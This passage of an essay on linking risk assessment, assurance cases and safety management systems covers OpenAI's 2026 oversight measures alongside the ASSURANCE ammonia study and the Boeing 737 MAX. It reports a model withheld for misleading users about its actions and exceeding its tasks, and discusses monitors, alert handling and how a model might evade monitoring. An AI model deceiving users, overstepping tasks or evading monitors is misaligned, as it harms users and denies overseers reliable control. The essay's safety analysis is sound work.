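The automatic pause partly deals with this, because ignoring an alert interrupts the training team's work. It also addresses the delayed shutdown in Mylius's analysis. However, an employee who is tired of interruptions can acknowledge an alert without investigating it. To detect this, OpenAI would need an indicator such as the share of planted alerts that staff investigate properly.

#### Objections to the guidelines

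In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where it was, but he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines rely on listing risks, a weakness that NASA's margin is meant to cover.

He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model stops on its own. This is a good suggestion because attempts, like near misses on the road, give earlier warning, and a company that counts only successful escapes learns little about how much it relies on its safeguards. He would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

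The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI has other rules for when employees start to use a model inside the company and for when customers get it. On the same day, it emerged that OpenAI had used one of those rules to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had misled users about its actions more often than its predecessor and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as part of the "normal course" of business.

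That decision was based on a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI had also promoted the original GPT-6 Astra by comparison, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to trick into breaking its rules. Such a comparison can justify refusing a model that has got worse, but it can't justify releasing an improved one, because the earlier model may not have been safe enough.

### November: safeguards at each stage

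OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies heavily on containment, and its training environments no longer connect to the live internet. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to company messages, code and the wider internet, so containment protects less and OpenAI depends more on alignment and live monitoring, IT之家 reports.

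A claim such as "the model cannot reach outside systems" may be true during training but become false as soon as the model is used internally. The safety case for internal use therefore needs different claims, and evidence from training only partly supports it.

OpenAI has also built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This speed will help little if the order comes late. For example, if staff had 15 minutes to answer an alert, an agent could keep working for nearly all of that time before they gave the order.

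OpenAI does use incidents to improve some of its safeguards. It replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, with new monitoring in place. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The governance framework does not require OpenAI to use past incidents in this way as evidence about its current safeguards. However, the test covers only known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI graded the misses itself.

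The pressure to release continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day before it published its account. A week later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company announced a general halt, but Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed a stage of pretraining, the first phase of building a model. It also pointed out that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks.

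### How much of a combined programme is this?

By the end of November OpenAI had described parts of most of the tools. It had published much less about whether they worked.

| Tool | What OpenAI has described | What is missing or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Capability tiers, tests, and estimates of probability and severity | A numerical limit, and a public model of how several safeguards could fail together |
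| Assurance case | A written justification for each model's risk, and safety cases for frontier training runs | A complete case for a named run or model, with its dissent |
| SMS | Vetoes, appraisals, an incident plan, pauses and postmortems | Records showing how often staff use a veto, miss an alert deadline or reopen a case |

OpenAI has agreed to show safety case documentation to an outside assessor, so some safety cases exist inside the company. It does not appear to have published one, and none of the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 is titled as a safety case. A complete case would contain details that help attackers, but the company could publish the claims, the dissent's main objections and its own answers to them without describing the weak points of its network.

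The links between the tools look stronger on paper than they did in May. Under the September guidelines, a new flaw can stop a training run, and an incident leads to a search for its causes. A rule also requiring a review of the risk estimate and the justification for any model already released after every serious incident would add the missing link, at least for models under the European Code.

### The outside assessors

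OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models from different points in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
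|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run, and less than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and cannot publish results on models kept inside the company |
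| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task already has the shape of an assurance case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors had an even chance of catching each attempt, five attempts would all escape notice only 3 per cent of the time, so a clean record would mean something. If they had a 1 per cent chance, even 100 attempts would go unnoticed 37 per cent of the time:

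$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Both figures are calculated as if each attempt had an independent chance of being detected, but a model that has a way to avoid the monitor may avoid it every time.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is better than the secrecy around most safety cases, although readers will still have to take some conclusions on trust.

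Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise on 12 September, which matched Anthropic's, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages and may speak only to certain people. More seriously, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the July incident and knew how such access works in practice.

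That missing check is the most important one for a safety management system (SMS), as Cullen recognised for the offshore industry. An assessor may spend four months studying a model's behaviour without learning whether anyone responded to the previous night's alerts.

### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI in the same week. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

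The figure of 80 is much larger than the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September, probably because the two counts use different definitions. OpenAI had also described the six as an initial set. If the case goes to trial, the court could examine evidence that no published framework provides, such as which incidents reached senior leaders and what those leaders then did about the safety documents.

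David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, supports part of Bonta's account of the company's culture. He left and argued in an October essay that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care, and that new rules alone won't fix this. He wants laboratories to copy the layered protections of nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson's criticism is one person's judgement, but it draws on his work on safety reports, the kind of document a hurried company is most likely to treat as a formality.

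The Indian Express found that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. The industry has no common standard for what to disclose, so a company that reports many incidents may simply be more open than its rivals.

### A safety case before each threshold

In late November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Common standards would require a company to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before a model crossed each capability threshold (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve.

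The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the $i$th word of a text the probability $p_i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction. Measuring perplexity during training takes little compute, so developers could use it to see that a threshold is near before anyone has built a dangerous product.

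Perplexity has a serious gap as a safety indicator. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new safety case. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check. The company suggests combining perplexity with other tests, which would help if the standards required a new safety case when any one of the measures triggered it.

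The proposal would turn the safety case from an internal document into a condition for further development, much as British offshore operators need HSE to accept their safety cases. But OpenAI's text leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

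## Arguments for and against combining the tools, and the studies that bear on them

Regulators and companies have joined the four tools mostly because it seemed sensible, without an experiment to show that it works. The argument for joining them has four steps:

1. Each tool answers a different question.
2. People using one tool make errors that people using another could catch.
3. They catch those errors only if somebody links the tools.
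4. A linked programme therefore finds more errors than the same tools kept apart.

The tools are used to answer different questions, almost by definition. The rest of the argument is about how people behave, and researchers have tested parts of it. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the links between the tools catch more errors than they spread. In the Nimrod programme, a false rating passed from the hazard log into the safety case and gained credibility in the process.

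### Seven teams assess one ammonia store

The best evidence on risk calculations comes from a European Union project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's HSE separately analysed the same ammonia store.

The store held up to 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in a refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised vessels. Ships, trucks and a pipeline supplied it. Every team had the same documents but used its own methods. Six of them calculated how often particular pipes, tanks and unloading arms would fail, and their results differed widely. One team estimated that the arm that unloads trucks would break or come loose once in 270 years, while another estimated once in 6.7 million years.

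The project's coordinators then looked for the reasons. One team had counted 10 metres of a 10-inch pipe, while two others had counted 900. One team assumed that ammonia flowed through the pipe for 20 hours a year, and others that it flowed all year. Some teams had taken different figures from the same data book. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of this to the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff, who could presumably have told them how often the pipe was in use.

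The coordinators set fixed values for the pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest.

| Event | Before the teams shared assumptions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
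| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. This slightly understates the spread, because estimates for the ship's arm still differed by a factor of 600 and estimates for the truck's tank had moved further apart.

The results for the pipes are still striking because the teams collected no new failure data. They wrote down their assumptions and agreed on them, which is much of what an assurance case requires of an analyst. This is probably the closest anyone has come to an experiment on linking a risk calculation to an explicit argument. However, it shows only that the link produces agreement, and the figure the six teams agreed on could still be wrong.

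The estimates for the truck's unloading arm illustrate the risk of discarding an outlier. The team with the highest estimate divided the failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off too soon, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the arm badly. Published data existed only for the first cause, so the analysts guessed the others, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the figure as exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. But a driver pulling away with the arm still attached is a fairly ordinary accident, so a project that discarded the highest estimate might have lost its most complete analysis.

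The six teams agreed much more closely on how the failures ranked by likelihood, so their figures could have helped a manager decide what to fix first. But the figures would have been a poor basis for comparison with a fixed limit, like the one for the pressure vessel. Instead of calculating frequencies, the seventh team counted barriers, which takes no account of how strong each one is. Its ranking was nearly the reverse of the others. It put a rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely events, while the other six teams put it among the least likely.

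The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. For a pressurised tank bursting in unfavourable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, much of the disagreement was over what "rupture" meant. Some analysts assumed that the steel tank would vanish and release everything at once, while others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid.

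A single team's error bars would not have shown how much the teams disagreed. In an earlier European exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, the ranges that teams gave for their own results were much narrower than the differences between teams. They recommend stating the assumptions clearly in the safety report, where the authority can check them, although they admit that reporting every assumption is difficult.

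One piece of evidence against combining the tools is that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, whichever method they used. At a plant as familiar as an ammonia store, a second method may find few hazards that the first one missed.

### Reviews of safety management systems

ASSURANCE left out management, so it provides no evidence about SMSs. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, searched for studies that had measured the effect of SMSs. The search found 2,009 articles, and 37 met the review's criteria. Only 14 of those concerned systems meant to prevent rare disasters, and none was about railways.

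Most of the 37 studies were weak. Eighteen relied entirely on what people reported about safety in their own organisations. A manager who thinks well of her safety system will probably also think well of her plant's safety, so such a survey can show a connection between the two even if the system has no effect. The only randomised trial, at 15 American factories, improved their safety programmes, but the researchers did not report whether fewer people got hurt.

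Two studies found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. This may be because the systems work, or because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. The results for major hazards were less encouraging. Scores from a standard audit of hazardous sites in Europe did not predict injuries or leaks. In the United States, researchers found only weak evidence that sites with few everyday injuries also had fewer disasters.

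Thomas concludes that an SMS appears to reduce accidents, but that nobody can say which of its elements matter. Earlier, in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), Robson, Clarke and colleagues selected 13 papers from more than 4,000 and found the evidence insufficient, which is the safer conclusion for rare disasters.

Better studies of disasters may never be possible, because disasters are so rare. Suppose that a plant without an SMS has a major accident once in 1,000 years, and that an SMS would halve that rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 45 accidents in the plants without an SMS and 23 in the plants with one. They would have to observe 1,000 plants of each kind for 45 years. To get an answer sooner, they would have to count more frequent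 events, such as leaks, and then argue that the results also apply to disasters.

### Can a reviewer tell a good argument from a bad one?

There is even less evidence about assurance cases. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, examined the benefits that supporters claim. Examples of use show that engineers thought the method worth trying, but not that the resulting systems were safer than they would otherwise have been. Companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential, so outsiders can't check whether systems with better arguments have fewer accidents.

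Whether an assurance case catches errors depends on the reviewer. Some researchers have tried to help reviewers with methods in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They slightly changed the inventors' own examples to look for absurd results, and found them for nine of the twelve methods.

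In one test, the method gave a score of 0.80 out of 1 to the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. They then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. An author could therefore raise a safety case's score by splitting up entries in the hazard log.

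Another method used the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete as an input. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this input from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent, which is too high for an analyst who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

These examples show that the methods sometimes fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be useful, but they think its inventors have to prove that it is. Applying elementary probability would have prevented the first absurd result, because the claim that all 21 hazards are under control can't be more probable than the claim that the worst one is. Researchers have since built a method on limits of this kind and report that it passes the same tests.

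Unaided judgement is not very consistent either. In an experiment by the inventors of one method, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again. Their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Experienced engineers may be more consistent, but it still seems wiser to ask a reviewer which assumption is weakest and what supports it than to ask for an overall score.

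### The step nobody has tested

None of these studies compares a linked programme with an unlinked one, though such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant 30 errors in the documents for a fictional plant and give the documents to several groups of engineers, with equal time for each group. Half of the groups would keep the tools separate, and half would compare results between tools as they worked. The ASSURANCE project shows that real organisations will take part in this kind of study.

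A company can make a rougher check with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose an analyst and a reviewer search the same safety documents separately. The analyst finds 20 errors and the reviewer finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. If they searched independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Suppose instead that they had both relied on the same wrong drawing, and 14 errors appeared on both lists. They would have found 21 different errors, and the formula would estimate a total of 21.4. The search would look almost complete because the drawing had led both people to miss the same errors.

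### Bias, and checkers who share their mistakes

Leveson made the best-known argument against safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. She warned that the person writing a safety case is biased towards favourable evidence, and pointed out that safety engineers had traditionally tried to show how a system could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or instructions for writing one, without testing whether safety cases worked, a criticism that still holds.

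Linking the tools could make the bias worse. If a company has already drafted the assurance case's top claim and an analyst's result misses the limit by a factor of two, the analyst will feel some pressure to find a more favourable failure rate, and the ASSURANCE project suggests that analysts can usually find one.

The usual reply is to make somebody argue the other side. Some researchers want authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and investigate each one. OpenAI's guidelines require a written dissent, and Greenblatt would replace the safety case with a risk report. These ideas are sensible, but asking for doubts is not enough. Bad evidence has to start an investigation, because it can disappear when it is only counted in a total. In the test with 21 hazards, the method that hid the bad evidence was designed to counter confirmation bias by having assessors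 score each item's weakness as well as its strength.

Separate tools may also share the same mistakes. Graydon and Holloway imagine two safety engineers, both known to be incompetent. One writes the hazard log and the other checks it. A manager records that they worked independently, and attendance records show that they went to training. Under one of the scoring methods, an assessor could then conclude "with very high confidence" that the log was trustworthy.

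An auditor can confirm independence from an organisation chart, but competence is much harder to see. One argument for combining the tools is that even one person using two of them has to ask two questions. That is true, but a second source of information helps more. A reviewer checking a failure rate from a data handbook should compare it with the maintenance records, because a second analyst using the same handbook will probably repeat any error in it.

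### Cost, and who is responsible

One serious objection to combining the tools, raised by Thomas, is that organisations keep adding elements to their safety systems and rarely remove any, while the budget stays limited. Each addition leaves less time for the rest, including the elements that matter most. Since nobody knows which those are, he thinks a manager would have to be very brave to drop any element.

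Combining the tools can increase paperwork. One of the confidence methods requires at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence, so an argument that cites 1,000 pieces would need at least 51,000. Cost was also one of the reasons for ending railway safety cases in Britain, though a fairly weak one. Supporters of combining reply that shared documents save work, because one hazard log can serve every tool. This is plausible if the company removes the duplicates. A company that buys a new document to connect the four it already has will probably take engineers away from the plant.

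Small firms have fewer people to spare, but in one study from Thomas's review, the small and medium-sized Spanish firms that combined technical precautions with measures aimed at people and organisation reduced injuries most effectively. The study concerned everyday injuries, and those firms may simply have tried harder. It doesn't show that a workshop with one dangerous machine needs four documents. The owner could list the hazards, the reasons for accepting each risk and the date of the next check on one sheet. Finding an independent reviewer is harder, though two firms could review each other.

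Dividing the tools among departments can also dilute responsibility, because each department may assume that another has checked. Naming one duty holder, who can refuse to accept the residual risk, makes it clear who is answerable but does not ensure that this person hears about problems.

### One good method, or a firm rule

Leveson proposed better hazard analysis instead, and developed STPA for that purpose. An organisation with a limited budget might well gain more from one thorough analysis than from four mediocre documents. But an analysis done before operation starts can't show that someone has since changed the test interval.

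Other critics prefer firm rules. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, calls this prescriptive approach "one size fits all" and classifies reasoned argument as a stronger kind of assurance, but gives no measurements to support the classification. Nobody has produced compelling evidence about the effectiveness of DO-178C, the main guidelines for aircraft software, either.

A rule can be enforced without anyone having to win an argument, which matters when a deadline is close. Rules work best for dangers that engineers already understand, such as a train passing a red signal. MITRE also lists a blended approach that uses rules for some things and arguments for others, and most industries already do this.

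### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

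In its safety assessment, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS "major" in normal flight, two categories below "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor that would cause it. The pilots in those tests therefore did not face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading also sets off.

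The rating mattered because American certification guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensor goes badly wrong once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in 10,000 failed to recover, the aircraft would crash once in a billion hours:

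$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-9}$$

If half of the crews failed, the rate would be $5 \times 10^{-6}$, or 5,000 times higher.

A fault tree would have placed pilot failure under an AND gate with sensor failure, so a reader could see how much depended on the pilots. But the analyst would still have had to estimate how often pilots would fail to cope. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relied on a similar estimate after the first crash. In December 2018 it calculated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope. If only 90 in 100 coped, the same reasoning would give about 150 crashes. The FAA's calculation showed a serious danger, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

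An assurance case would have been the most likely tool to expose the assumption. Its author would have had to write a claim such as "crews will stop an unintended activation in time when a sensor fails" and cite the simulator tests as evidence. A reviewer could then have asked whether the sensor had failed in the tests. American rules did not require an explicit safety case. NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* treats the explicit argument as the main thing an assurance case adds to guidelines that specify only the evidence. According to SRI, the research institute that issued an expanded part of the report, three of the report's authors worked for Boeing, so the company had people who understood the method.

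An assurance case for the Boeing 737 MAX might still have failed. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. A motivated author could have argued that pilots had been trained for decades to handle a runaway stabiliser. That claim would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who did not ask about the warnings.

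Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Under an effective SMS, the people who rated the hazard should have received the pilot's result and reviewed their rating when the design changed.

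Having a safety management system (SMS) does not guarantee that it is effective. International standards had called for manufacturers to have an SMS since 2013, but the FAA made one compulsory only in 2024. Boeing had already introduced one voluntarily when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed the panel at the factory and refitted it without four bolts, and the NTSB found no record of the removal. In February, an expert group set up by Congress reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety.

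A firm rule could have done better than any of the four tools, but only if it did not depend on the hazard rating. The existing ban on catastrophic single faults did not cover MCAS because of Boeing's assumption about pilots. After regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never to overpower the pilots' controls. A rule requiring two sensors for any software able to push the nose down would have forced Boeing to make the sensor change before anyone estimated a pilot's reaction time.
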